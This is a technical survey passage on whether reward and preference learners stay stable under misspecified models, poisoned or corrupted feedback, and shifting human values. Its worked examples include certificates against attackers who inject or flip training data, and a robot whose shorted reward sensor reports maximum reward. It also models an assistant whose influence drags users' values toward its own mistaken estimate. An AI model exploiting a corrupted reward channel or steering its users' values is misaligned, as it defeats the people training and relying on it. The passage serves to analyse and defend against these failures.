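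The gain for a reward learner is smaller than it looks, because a learner that gives equal probability to two opposite reward functions may predict people's choices perfectly and still be unable to determine which action would help a particular person.

### When beliefs shape the data

A robot that thinks its user hates help in the kitchen will stay out of the kitchen, so the user will have no occasion to correct it. The learner's beliefs affect its actions, which affect the data it sees and therefore which hypothesis fits best. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) proved in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that beliefs eventually concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the data from the learner's past mix of actions.

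Esponda and Pouzo had formalized this loop in 2016 with a condition called Berk-Nash equilibrium. A hypothesis meets the condition if, when a learner is certain of it and acts on it, no other hypothesis on the list fits the resulting data better. Beliefs can converge to certainty only in a hypothesis that meets the condition. But several hypotheses may meet it, and beliefs move away from some of them.

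*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) describes a seller with two such outcomes. The seller produces 1 or 2 units, and a rival sees this choice and then produces 1 or 2 units itself. The rival produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produces 2. The seller wrongly assumes that the rival cannot see its choice, so it tries to learn a single probability that the rival produces 2. The seller's profit is a(4.5 − a − y), where a is its own output and y is the rival's, so 2 units is the better choice whenever the seller thinks the rival is more likely to produce 1 than 2.

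A seller that produces 2 sees the rival hold back, keeps producing 2, and earns about 2.33 per round. A seller that produces 1 sees the rival produce 2 most of the time, concludes that the market has no room for more, and earns about 1.83. But the rival produces that much because the seller produces only 1. Early luck can lead the seller to either outcome. Both therefore have positive probability from every prior with full support, and no such prior guarantees the better one.

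A prior can also prevent a learner from ever reaching the better outcome. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank chooses between a floating currency and one pegged to the dollar. It knows that speculators never attack a floating currency, but it is unsure whether they would attack a pegged one with probability 10% (the true value) or 90%. If its prior favours 90% strongly enough, it floats the currency, learns nothing about what would happen under a peg, and never switches. The peg would have given it an average payoff of 1.15 per period instead of 0.5.

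The bank is wrong about other things, but its list contains the true chance of an attack, so adding hypotheses about attacks would not help. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, found the same difficulty among players who learn the unknown payoffs of a game from a finite list that includes the truth. Learning can lead to the same outcome from every starting point only if, at every equilibrium, the payoffs players observe distinguish the truth from all other hypotheses. Certainty in the truth is always locally stable, so players who start close enough to it are likely to remain close.

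Some learners have no stable belief but still behave regularly over time. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and assumes a demand curve that cannot fit the true sales at both prices. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting curve makes 10 look more profitable, and if it always charges 10, the best-fitting curve makes 2 look more profitable. The price never settles, but the share of rounds in which the seller charges 10 converges to 1/36 from every start. The share therefore has a region of attraction even though the beliefs do not. In the long run, the share also closely follows a deterministic equation, which makes it more like the systems that control engineers study.

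### A region of attraction for beliefs

When feedback is random, an unlucky run can drive even a learner that starts very close to the truth away from it. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, therefore define stability by the probability that μ, the learner's list of probabilities over hypotheses, converges to certainty in one hypothesis, ω.

- Certainty in ω is locally stable if, for any probability below one, all starting beliefs close enough to it converge to it with at least that probability.
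- It is globally stable if beliefs converge to it with probability one from every prior with full support.
- It is unstable if beliefs that start near it, but short of certainty, leave some fixed neighbourhood of it with probability one.

To find out which of these holds, they compare how well two hypotheses predict the feedback at a given belief. Let ω(z) and ω′(z) be the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to feedback z at that belief. For a positive number q, ω q-dominates ω′ if

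E[(ω′(z)/ω(z))^q] ≤ 1

where the average E is over the feedback that people really give at that belief. If this holds strictly for some q, then ω also has the smaller KL divergence.

Let R be the probability of ω′ divided by the probability of ω. By Bayes' rule, each piece of feedback multiplies R by ω′(z)/ω(z), and so multiplies R^q by the quantity inside the average. Wherever ω q-dominates ω′, R^q therefore does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

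If ω is the truth and the learner's model is correct, the condition holds with q = 1 at every belief. The true probabilities in the average cancel the ω(z) in the denominator, leaving the sum of ω′(z) over all z, which is 1. The odds against the truth therefore never rise on average, however the learner behaves. If the learner starts out 99% confident in the truth, the chance that its confidence ever falls to 50% is at most about 1%. A designer can state this guarantee without knowing which hypothesis is true. But the guarantee only limits how far beliefs move away from the truth, and does not ensure that they approach it. For example, the robot that stays out of the kitchen satisfies it because its odds never change.

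A misspecified learner needs a separate check. Suppose that a person prefers the first of two options with probability 0.6, while hypothesis A puts this probability at 0.55 and hypothesis B puts it at 0.45. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first option is actually better by about 0.4, but it is better by about 0.2 under A and worse by about 0.2 under B. Neither hypothesis is correct, but A has the options in the right order.

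Let R be the probability of B divided by the probability of A. A signal multiplies R by 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818, and its absence multiplies R by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.222. The average factors are

- for R: 0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 1.222 ≈ 0.980
- for R²: 0.6 × 0.669 + 0.4 × 1.494 ≈ 0.999

Both factors are below one, so A q-dominates B for q = 1 and q = 2. For q = 3, the factor is about 1.059, so A does not q-dominate B.

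If R starts at 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches 0.1 is at most 10%, because a quantity that is never negative and has more than a 1/10 chance of reaching ten times its starting value would have to rise on average, and R does not. The same argument applied to R², which would have to grow from 0.0001 to 0.01, lowers the bound to 1%. The exact chance is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, because R needs twelve more rises than falls to reach 0.1.

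In this example the data do not depend on beliefs, so beliefs converge to A from any full-support prior. The bound matters when the data do depend on beliefs. Suppose the figures above hold only while R is below 0.1, and beyond that the learner asks different questions, with unknown results. The calculation is still valid until R reaches 0.1. From any start with R at or below 0.01, beliefs converge to A with probability at least 99%, so these starts form a region of attraction in a probabilistic sense.

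With several rival hypotheses, Frick and colleagues sum the q-th powers of each rival's ratio to ω. The sum, V, closely resembles a Lyapunov function because it is zero at certainty in ω, positive elsewhere, and falls on average. In a deterministic system, no path leaves a level set on which V falls, whereas here the chance of ever leaving the set where V is below c is at most the starting value of V divided by c. The bound also covers bursts of bad feedback. If an attacker fakes five answers in favour of B, R rises from 0.01 to about 0.027, and the bound on the chance of R reaching 0.1 rises from 1% to about 7%.

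KL divergence alone would not support this argument. If ω has the smaller divergence, the logarithm of R falls on average. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so its average can fall even when R has a small chance of a large rise. Frick and colleagues construct a case where ω has the smaller divergence at all nearby beliefs but certainty in ω is still unstable. Their theorem requires a single q that works throughout a neighbourhood.

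Fudenberg and colleagues found an exact condition for a learner that chooses among finitely many actions. When the learner keeps taking a given action, one or more hypotheses fit best. The action persists with high probability from every belief close enough to these hypotheses if and only if it is the single best action under every belief over them. They use a pricing example to show why being best under only one of these hypotheses is not enough. Customers value a product at anything from 3 to 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally well. The seller's beliefs wander as in the coin example, and once the seller is confident of the lower range, it lowers the price.

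### Small errors when learning slows down

Whether a slightly wrong model of people leads to only slightly wrong beliefs depends on how much information the learner keeps gathering as it grows confident.

Frick and colleagues analyse a worker who pays for feedback on their own ability. The chance of good news is aω + β, where ω is ability, a is the precision of the feedback, and β is the rate of good news unrelated to ability. As the worker becomes sure of their ability, more feedback stops being worth its cost, so a falls towards zero. Good news is then almost equally likely at every ability level, so certainty about any ability level is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

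The same formula can describe an AI assistant that learns from its user's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user may value long answers a little (ω = 0.2) or a lot (ω = 0.6), and that a is how directly the assistant probes this preference. The assistant assumes that users approve out of politeness 30% of the time, but the true rate is 31%. This user in fact values long answers only a little.

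| Directness a | True chance of approval | Prediction if ω = 0.2 | Prediction if ω = 0.6 | Closer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.2, the truth |
| 0.06 | 0.322 | 0.312 | 0.336 | 0.2, the truth |
| 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.306 | 0.6 |

When the assistant asks direct questions, the extra percentage point of approvals given out of politeness hardly matters. When it barely asks, these extra approvals exceed the difference between the hypotheses' predictions, and the assistant attributes them to a taste for long answers. The assistant barely asks when it is nearly certain of either hypothesis, so certainty in the truth is unstable, while certainty in the false hypothesis is stable, and it ends up sure that its user loves long answers.

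Frick and colleagues proved this for any finite list of hypotheses and an error of any size. If precision has a cost and the learner would have found the truth with the correct β, then underestimating β makes it certain of the highest ω on its list, and overestimating β makes it certain of the lowest. This happens from every prior with full support, whatever the truth. They found the same fragility among consumers who judge a product's safety by whether earlier customers bought it. If consumers even slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks, they all become convinced that the product is as safe as it could be. These theorems only describe behavior in the limit, so a designer can't use them to work out how long a tiny error would take to mislead the learner.

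*Bounded Rationality And Learning* (Bohren and Hauser, 2017) has a more reassuring result for settings where informative data keep arriving. Learners take turns choosing between two actions, see what earlier learners chose, and try to infer which of two states of the world is the true one. If their models of the evidence and of each other are close enough to correct, all of them learn the truth with probability one, even when their biases differ. Small errors do not accumulate, because at every belief the true state predicts the data better than the other state by at least a fixed amount, and a small enough error cannot reverse that.

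Larger errors can prevent learners from reaching the truth. In one of Bohren and Hauser's applications, some learners slant all evidence towards one state and the others don't allow for it. As the slant and the number of slanted learners grow, beliefs at first still converge to the true state, then stop converging, and finally settle on the wrong state. The published version, *Learning With Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021), shows how to apply their criterion for long-run beliefs to individual learners as well as groups.

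The two results suggest a remedy, which is to make the learner keep asking questions. Frick and colleagues discuss a learner that receives a small amount of free information in every period. The less it receives, the smaller the error it can tolerate. For the assistant, keeping a at 0.06 or more would be enough. The true hypothesis is then the closer one at every belief, and another of their theorems applies. This theorem allows one to eliminate any hypothesis that some other hypothesis beats at every belief, then repeat the test with those that remain. If only one is left, it is globally stable, provided that the learner's behaviour varies continuously with its beliefs. The assistant would then learn the truth from every prior with full support, but it would have to keep asking direct questions whose answers it is already almost sure of.

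### Applying the theorems to human values

These results apply most directly to machines that keep an explicit list of possible reward functions and update the probability of each by Bayes' rule, as some robots do. A language model trained by gradient descent has no such list, so learners of that kind need separate theorems.

To predict feedback, the learner needs both a reward function and a model of how people respond, including how often they err, flatter or lose patience. Each hypothesis is therefore a pair consisting of a reward function and a response model. In the assistant's case, the only mistake was in the response model, and the only damage was to its beliefs about the reward function. If two reward functions predict the same feedback under every behaviour, the ratio of their probabilities stays as the prior set it, so the learner can again at best become certain of a set of equivalent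 reward functions.

The theorems also assume that the true feedback depends only on the learner's current belief or action, not on what happened earlier. A user who has lost trust in a machine after a bad week, or whose tastes have changed, does not fit this assumption. To cover such a user, the state would have to include the user's trust or tastes as well as the learner's beliefs.

Designers can check some of the conditions by examining the machine alone. They can confirm that the prior excludes no hypothesis on the list and that behaviour varies continuously with beliefs. They can also look for behaviour under which two hypotheses make the same predictions, which would reveal traps like the central bank's.

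Designers cannot check q-dominance or find the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence in this way, because both depend on the feedback that people actually give. When the data do not depend on beliefs, Berk's theorem and that of Bervoets and colleagues hold whatever the truth is. From these theorems a designer can know that beliefs will approach the best fit, but not what the best fit is.

A designer who can bound the true feedback process can also check the condition for every process within the bounds. In the example with A and B, the average factor for R is at most one whenever the true chance of the signal is 0.55 or more, so the 10% bound holds for all such chances. The 1% bound holds over a narrower range, because the factor for R² stays below one only if the true chance is above about 0.599. Likewise, the minimum of 0.06 protects the assistant if its estimate of politeness is off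 by at most one percentage point. The proof takes such limits as given, so the designer has to get them from studies of how people respond.

Ba, in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies learners that compare their model with a competitor and can switch. Some wrong models survive even when the competitor is correct and the data are unlimited. Whether a model survives depends on how accurately it predicts the outcomes that it leads the learner to produce, and on how tightly the prior concentrates on the beliefs that predict those outcomes. A simple wrong model with a concentrated prior can even be harder to displace than a complex correct one. The seller that restricts its own output has a wrong model that can survive, since its estimate of the rival matches everything it observes. Dearnaley's argument relied on a similar ability to replace a bad model, since he expected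 a Bayesian agent to look for a missing hypothesis after enough contrary evidence.

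## Theorems on gradient learners that receive wrong or hostile feedback

A learner that uses gradient descent moves a single estimate downhill on a loss. If some of the feedback is wrong, the direction is wrong too:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇J(θₜ) + wₜ)

Here J is the loss that honest feedback would produce, ∇J is its gradient, η is the step size, and wₜ is the error that bad feedback adds at step t.

### The effect of a constant push

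Let V measure how far the estimate is from its target, and let W be the size of the largest error. Input-to-state stability then requires that, from every start and for every W,

V(θₜ) ≤ β(V(θ₀), t) + γ(W)

The term β depends on the starting point and fades to zero as t grows, so a wrong start does only temporary damage. The term γ is zero when W is zero and grows with W, so continuing bad feedback does lasting but limited damage.

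Many processes meet this condition only if the disturbance is small. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which W must stay below some limit but the process may start anywhere. A weaker property, local input-to-state stability, limits both the disturbance and the starting point.

The invented learner whose error e changes at the rate ė = −e + e³ has only the local property, because it does not recover from starting errors larger than 1 in magnitude. If biased feedback adds a constant d, the rate becomes ė = −e + e³ + d.

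| Push d | Resting error | Starts that recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −1.05 to 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | −1.09 to 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | −1.13 to 0.79 |
| above 0.385 | none | none |

The push moves the resting point and shrinks the safe range on the side it pushes towards. A learner that starts with an error of 0.9 recovers under honest feedback, but its error grows when d = 0.2. The learner's correction, e − e³, is never stronger than about 0.385, so a larger push overcomes it from every start.

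If the bad feedback can change direction, as a hostile user's might, a start is safe only if it is safe against both directions. For pushes of at most 0.2, V = e² falls whenever the error e is between 0.21 and 0.88 in size. Every start with an error below 0.88 in size therefore ends with an error of about 0.21 or less, whatever the order of the pushes.

### How strongly the loss pulls the estimate back

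In many dimensions, the gradient takes the place of the correction e − e³. The usual way to guarantee that it is strong enough is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. If J* is the lowest value of the loss, the condition requires a positive constant c such that, at every θ,

‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ c(J(θ) − J*)

The loss need not be convex, but its gradient must be nonzero wherever the loss is above its minimum, so gradient descent can settle only at a minimum. With accurate gradients and a small enough step size, the excess loss J − J* shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

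Cui and colleagues replace the right-hand side with a more flexible bound, ‖∇J‖ ≥ p(J − J*), where p is increasing and p(0) = 0. The function p gives a guaranteed minimum size for the gradient at each value of the loss above its minimum. They also assume that the loss has a single lowest point, that it grows without limit towards the edges of the permitted set, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L within each level set. The step size must be at most 1/L.

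Their Lyapunov function is the excess loss, V = J − J*. A step that stays within the level set increases V by at most (η/2)(‖w‖² − ‖∇J‖²), so V falls whenever the gradient ∇J is larger in norm than the error w. If the error is at most half of p(V), the guaranteed minimum size of the gradient, V falls by at least (3η/8)p². So if the error bound W is below half the greatest value of p, the estimate approaches the region where p(J − J*) ≤ 2W from every starting point.

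The learner withstands errors of any fixed size if p grows without limit far from the minimum, but only errors below a certain size if p levels off. The pull may also weaken with distance, as it does for the loss log(1 + z²), whose slope is about 2/z when z is large. With accurate gradients, the learner still recovers from every start, but a constant outward push of 0.1 prevents recovery from starts beyond z ≈ 20. A learner that gives less weight to feedback the more it contradicts the current estimate could have a pull of this kind.

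Cui and colleagues apply the theorem to a standard control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which a learner tunes the numbers that turn measurements of a machine into control forces. In the simplest case there is only one such number, k, and the loss is (k² + 1)/(2k). The slope of this loss approaches 1/2 for large k, so the guarantee covers only errors of limited size. They also simulated a cart that balances a pole, and added a sum of 100 sine waves to each component of the gradient. With waves of height 1, ordinary gradient descent came close to the best controller after about 15,000 steps and stayed there, and two other, more sophisticated methods did the same after about 500. With waves of height 20, all three methods produced controllers that let the pole fall.

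### What a reward-learning loss would have to satisfy

One can check the theorem's conditions for a learner that fits comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, although the theorem is not about rewards. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025), in *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems*, did most of this checking when they studied logistic regression, which uses the same loss. The loss grows without limit in every direction, and its gradient changes at a bounded rate, under the same two conditions that give it a single finite minimum. A bounded p exists, but not an unbounded one. Their own theorem concerns random errors, like those of careless graders in language-model training. It shows that if the noise is weak enough, the estimate is close to the minimum with high probability once the effect of the starting point has faded.

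The pull is bounded because a single comparison can add only a limited amount to the gradient, however wrong the estimate is. Dishonest answers also have a limited effect, because reversing an answer changes that comparison's contribution by exactly x, the difference between the options' features, whatever the current estimate. If people reverse a share s of the answers, the error in the average gradient is therefore at most s times the length of the longest x. A designer can compute this bound without knowing θ*.

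In the earlier example, 99 of 100 people prefer the same one of two options. The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.99, which never exceeds 0.01 however large θ becomes, so the theorem covers errors below 0.005 at best. Reversing the lone dissenter's answer introduces an error of 0.01, which makes the vote unanimous and the estimate grow forever. With a 60–40 split, the estimate stays finite until all 40 dissenting answers are reversed, so this learner is more robust when people disagree.

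A finite estimate may still be useless. In the 60–40 case, reversing 11 of the 60 majority answers makes the learner prefer the wrong option. A designer would need to show that the estimate ends up in a region containing only acceptable rewards, which is a stricter requirement than stability.

Engineers often add a penalty such as (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Its slope grows without limit as θ grows, so the learner withstands errors of any fixed size. With 99 of 100 answers in agreement and μ = 0.01, reversing the one that disagrees moves the estimate only from about 3.14 to 3.36. The penalty also distorts the estimate when all the feedback is honest, lowering it in this example from 4.6 to about 3.14.

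The theorem also assumes a single lowest point. In reward learning, several rewards can be equivalent, so a designer has to pick one as the target or define stability relative to a set of minimisers, as Sontag (2025) does in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*. If developers train the whole network, no version of the PL condition can hold on a region that contains a local minimum above J*, because the gradient is zero there. Sontag describes local versions that need to hold only near the lowest value. These could certify only starting points inside a level set around a good minimum.

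When the learner's beliefs affect its data, the gradient error depends on the estimate. Cui and colleagues show that any part of the error that is always at most half of p(J − J*) does no lasting harm, and only the rest counts as a disturbance. This bound shrinks to zero as J approaches its minimum J*. An assistant that misreads its user badly when its estimate is far off, but reads them accurately when the estimate is nearly right, could therefore still converge exactly. The target is always the minimum of J, which may rank the options wrongly if the model is misspecified.

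### Attackers who watch the learner

The gradient theorem treats all errors of a given size alike, so it covers the worst sequence of errors even if most of the feedback is honest. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that attackers usually control only a small share of the data. Its certificates cover an attacker who sees every estimate and chooses each false data point accordingly, whereas earlier certificates dealt with an attacker who alters a dataset once, before training.

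At each step, the learner receives one data point z and applies its learning rule. With probability ε the attacker chooses z from a permitted set, and otherwise z comes from the honest distribution. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some loss ℓ(θ), such as the squared error. For any function λ of the estimate, Bose and colleagues prove that this average is at most

c = the maximum, over all θ and all permitted false points, of E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ)

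where θ′ is the next estimate and E averages over both honest and false data.

The proof uses linear programming duality, but a direct argument shows why the bound holds. By the definition of c, λ changes on average by at most c − ℓ(θ) in one step, whatever the attacker does. When we add up these changes over T steps, the intermediate values of λ cancel, so the average loss is at most c plus 1/T times the average drop in λ from start to finish. If λ is bounded below, the second term vanishes as T grows.

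Like a Lyapunov function, λ has to fall on average wherever the loss is above c. Unlike one, it doesn't have to be zero at the target, and the guarantee is weaker because it bounds the average loss over time, not the loss at the worst moment. Any λ gives a valid bound, so the task is to find one that makes c small. Bose and colleagues do this for two kinds of learner, using quadratic functions and convex optimisation.

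#### Estimating an average

The first learner updates its estimate θ of an average μ with each data point z by the rule θ ← θ + η(z − θ). With η = 0.1 and honest data, each step removes a tenth of the expected error, so the expected error from a wrong start falls to 1% of its original size in 44 steps. If an attacker supplies 5% of the points and places them 10 units above μ, the long-run average of the estimate rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for as long as the attack lasts. A smaller η doesn't reduce this shift, and it slows recovery from a wrong start. At η = 0.01, reaching the same 1% takes 459 steps.

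To see the bound at work, suppose that the honest points have variance 1, and that the attacker may choose a new position a, up to 10 units from μ on either side, for each false point. If e is the error, e² changes in one step by an average of

−0.19e² + 0.009ea + 0.0005a² + 0.0095

The attacker does best with a = 10 when e is positive and a = −10 when e is negative. With λ = 7.31e², the quantity to maximise for positive e is about −0.389e² + 0.658e + 0.435, which is never more than 0.713. No strategy can therefore push the long-run average squared error above 0.713. An attacker who always stays on the same side achieves an average of 0.55, and without an attack the average is 0.05.

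The certificate assumes that each point is false with a fixed, independent probability ε, so it doesn't cover attackers who can choose when to act and send all their false points together. Ten false points in a row would move a correct estimate by about 6.5, but if ε is 5%, the chance that any given ten points are all false is about 1 in 10 trillion.

As a defence, Bose and colleagues add random noise to each update and use the certificate to help choose the noise's shape. They chose it using 10 randomly drawn distributions in 20 dimensions, tested it on 50 others, and report that it clearly outperformed having no defence. This is hard to reconcile with their own bound, where the noise appears only in a term that is never negative, so it can increase the certified error but not reduce it.

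#### Classifying examples and scoring answers

The second learner separates two classes with a straight boundary. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero for examples already well on the right side, and a penalty of strength σ. If the estimate's length starts at or below 1/σ, the penalty keeps it there, which makes the maximum in the bound finite. Bose and colleagues split the problem into two cases according to whether the false point triggers an update, relax each case to a convex program, and take the larger result.

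They tested this on three sets of images, with the attacker controlling 1% to 5% of the data. For example, they used other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, to choose the settings of a learner that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. They then tried two attacks that used the gradient to find harmful points and one that reversed labels. The loss under the best attack was consistently below the certified bound, and the damage an ideal attacker could do lies between the two.

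They also certified a simple reward learner, which is unusual in work of this kind. It predicts the helpfulness or correctness of an answer as θ·x, where x contains 30 features derived from the language model BERT. It is trained on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people scored from 0 to 4. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that some values of η and σ protect this learner and others leave it vulnerable.

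The certificate describes the long run, which may take many steps to reach. Each step multiplies the starting estimate's contribution by 1 − ησ. At the largest values searched, η = 0.005 and σ = 0.06, this factor alone takes about 15,000 steps to reduce the contribution to 1% of its initial size. At the smallest values, it takes about 31 million steps.

A designer also needs to know the honest distribution to compute the bound. Bose and colleagues either sample it from data they assume is clean or tune the learner on a collection of similar problems. The resulting guarantee holds for the distributions in the sample, and for others only if they are similar enough, as with the values of θ* that Mehta and colleagues sampled for their robot arm.

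### Cross-checking corrupt rewards

The averaging learner never gets rid of the attacker's influence, but an older result gives a condition under which a learner can remove it entirely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers a machine that observes a reward in each situation, where faults or manipulation may make the observed reward differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

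Everitt and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the corruption, any strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Their proof uses a symmetry. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and that the corruption undoes the change. The machine observes the same rewards as before, but the strategy that was best is now the worst.

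The machine can do better if it can learn about the reward of one situation while in another, for example from stories or from a supervisor's evaluations. If observations are corrupt in at most q situations, the machine can work out all the true rewards provided it can observe each one either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q different situations. With q = 2, five situations are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward and the machine can take the majority value. The robot in the shower would learn from evaluations it receives elsewhere that standing in the shower is worthless.

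This result holds for any starting beliefs, but the time needed may be very long. In the proof, the machine moves at random. For 10 situations, two actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two situations, the proof's bound on the expected time is about 20 million steps.

The condition also assumes that corruption depends on where the machine is when it observes, not on what it observes. This assumption suits a faulty sensor better than a mistaken person. If people overrate the same outcome from every viewpoint, all the observations agree and the vote returns the wrong value. Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing irrational supervisors under different assumptions.

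### When people's values keep changing

A learner can also stay wrong permanently because its target moves. If μ in the averaging example rises by v at each step, the estimate ends up v/η behind it on average. For v = 0.01, the lag is 0.1 at η = 0.1 and 1 at η = 0.01. Small steps reduce noise but make the learner slow to follow a change. Steps that shrink as 1/n, which helped the cautious learner settle on a mixture of hypotheses, are worse still. The estimate is then the average of all past data, so it lags by half the total distance the target has moved.

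Machines that advise people may also influence the values they are trying to learn. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three moving quantities. Let h be the values a user holds now, θ the AI assistant's estimate of them, and θ* the values that best suit current social conditions. They make no claim that θ* is morally right, but one can read it as the correct values in the earlier model of an overseer who reflects. For one user and one assistant,

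ḣ = k(θ* − h) + a(θ − h) and θ̇ = η(h − θ)

The user learns from experience at rate k, and the assistant learns from the user at rate η. The assistant also pulls the user towards its own estimate with strength a, called "alignment strength" in the paper although it measures influence.

If θ* moves at a steady speed v, the assistant ends up v/η behind the user, and the user ends up (v/k)(1 + a/η) behind θ*. With the default values of v = 0.002, k = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the gap between assistant and user is 0.02 whatever the value of a. The user's lag behind θ* is 0.04 without any influence (a = 0), 0.08 at a = 0.1 and 0.24 at a = 0.5. An evaluation that compared the assistant only with its user would give the same result in all three cases.

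These formulas follow from the equations, but one of the paper's stronger conclusions needs qualification. Tomašev and colleagues simulate a sudden change in θ* and describe strongly influenced users as trapped in outdated values. In the equations for a single pair, stronger influence slows recovery but never prevents it. The pair converges to θ* from any start and after any shock, once θ* stops moving. The slowest part of the error takes about 46 steps to fall to 37% of its size at a = 0.1 and about 128 steps at a = 0.5, and the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock.

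They propose that the assistant reduce its influence and learn faster when the user is far from θ*. This speeds up recovery in their simulations, but the method requires the distance between h and θ*, and the assistant, like the robot arm, has no access to θ*.

The prospects for recovery change if people also shape the conditions they adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues let θ* move towards the population's average values at a rate κ, in addition to any outside drift, and show that the assistants' influence then slows social change itself. Their equations also imply that, without outside drift, the user, the assistant and θ* still converge, but to a weighted average of their starting values, with weights of 1 for the user, a/η for the assistant and k/κ for θ*. If the user and θ* start at 0 and the assistant's estimate starts at 1, with a = η and k = κ, all three end at 1/3. If a is instead five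 times η, they end at about 0.71. The assistant's initial mistake is then part of the shared values, and no disagreement remains to reveal it.

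## Computing a region of attraction with sum-of-squares polynomials

The Lyapunov functions so far (a squared error, an excess loss and a sum of powered odds) came from somebody's insight. Most learning rules don't suggest such a function. If the rule is polynomial, a computer can search for a Lyapunov function V and prove that it works in the same calculation. To prove each inequality that V must satisfy, the computer writes the polynomial that has to be nonnegative as a sum of squares (SOS), which can never be negative.

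### The conditions and the multiplier

Let the error e be a list of numbers that changes at the rate ė = f(e), where f is polynomial and f(0) = 0. Let V be a polynomial in e with unknown coefficients. To certify the level set V ≤ γ, we must show that V is positive away from zero and that its rate of change along paths, V̇ = ∇V·f, is negative at every nonzero point of the set.

For the first condition, the computer requires V − ε‖e‖² to be a sum of squares, where ε is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁶. The second needs more care. V usually rises somewhere outside the level set, so −V̇ is negative there and cannot be a sum of squares. The remedy is a multiplier s(e), itself a sum of squares, for which

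−V̇ − ε‖e‖² + (V − γ)s

is a sum of squares. Inside the level set, V − γ is at most zero, so the last term can only lower the expression. Since the whole expression is still nonnegative, −V̇ must be at least ε‖e‖². Outside the set the last term is positive and can make up for a V that rises. Biswas, Ignatyev and colleagues (2023), in *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, derive both conditions from a general theorem of algebra about when a set defined by polynomial inequalities is empty.

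To test whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, the computer writes it as zᵀQz, where z lists simple powers of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix, called a Gram matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that yᵀQy is never negative for any vector y. Take e⁴ − e² + 1 with z = (1, e, e²). Every Gram matrix for it has the form

| | 1 | e | e² |
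|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | t |
| **e** | 0 | −1 − 2t | 0 |
| **e²** | t | 0 | 1 |

with one free number t, because e² can arise either as e·e or as 1·e². The matrix is positive semidefinite when t lies between −1 and −1/2. At t = −1 it gives the decomposition (1 − e²)² + e².

The search for t is a small semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices. If V is known, the coefficients of the multiplier are unknowns along with t. They enter the equations linearly, so the problem remains convex and standard software can solve it.

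If the search fails, the learner may still recover. Some polynomials are never negative but cannot be written as sums of squares, and *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (Gulisano and Gabiccini, 2025) gives a classic example. The search might also have succeeded with a V of higher degree.

### The cubic example by hand

For the invented learner ė = −e + e³ with V = e², the rate of change is V̇ = −2e² + 2e⁴. Leave out ε for the moment and choose the multiplier s = 2e². The expression to check is then

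2e² − 2e⁴ + (e² − γ)·2e² = 2(1 − γ)e²

The fourth powers cancel, leaving a square for every level γ below 1. The proof therefore covers every set e² ≤ γ with γ < 1, and these sets together make up the exact region of attraction. Restoring ε = 10⁻⁶ lowers the highest certified level only to 0.9999995.

A computer has to search for the multiplier, for example among those of the form s = ce² with c unknown. The expression then becomes (2 − γc)e² + (c − 2)e⁴, and its Gram matrix for z = (e, e²) is diagonal, with entries 2 − γc and c − 2. Both must be nonnegative, so c ≥ 2 and γc ≤ 2, and the highest possible level is γ = 1, at c = 2. A constant multiplier would fail because it adds no e⁴ term to cancel −2e⁴. Users therefore have to choose a high enough degree for the multiplier before they start.

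### Searching for V and the multiplier together

When V is also unknown, the term (V − γ)s contains products of unknown coefficients, and the problem is no longer convex. For example, the pairs γ = 1, c = 2 and γ = 0.1, c = 20 both satisfy the condition γc ≤ 2, but their midpoint, γ = 0.55, c = 11, does not, because there γc = 6.05.

With V fixed and only the level and the multiplier unknown, the computer can get round this by trial. It fixes γ, asks whether any multiplier works, and raises γ until none does. The usual method for finding V as well, called V-s iteration, builds on this step:

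1. Take a first V from the linearised learning rule, which is accurate near the equilibrium.
2. Hold V fixed and find the highest level γ that some multiplier can certify.
3. Hold that multiplier and γ fixed and look for a new V that satisfies the conditions.
4. Rescale the new V and return to step 2.

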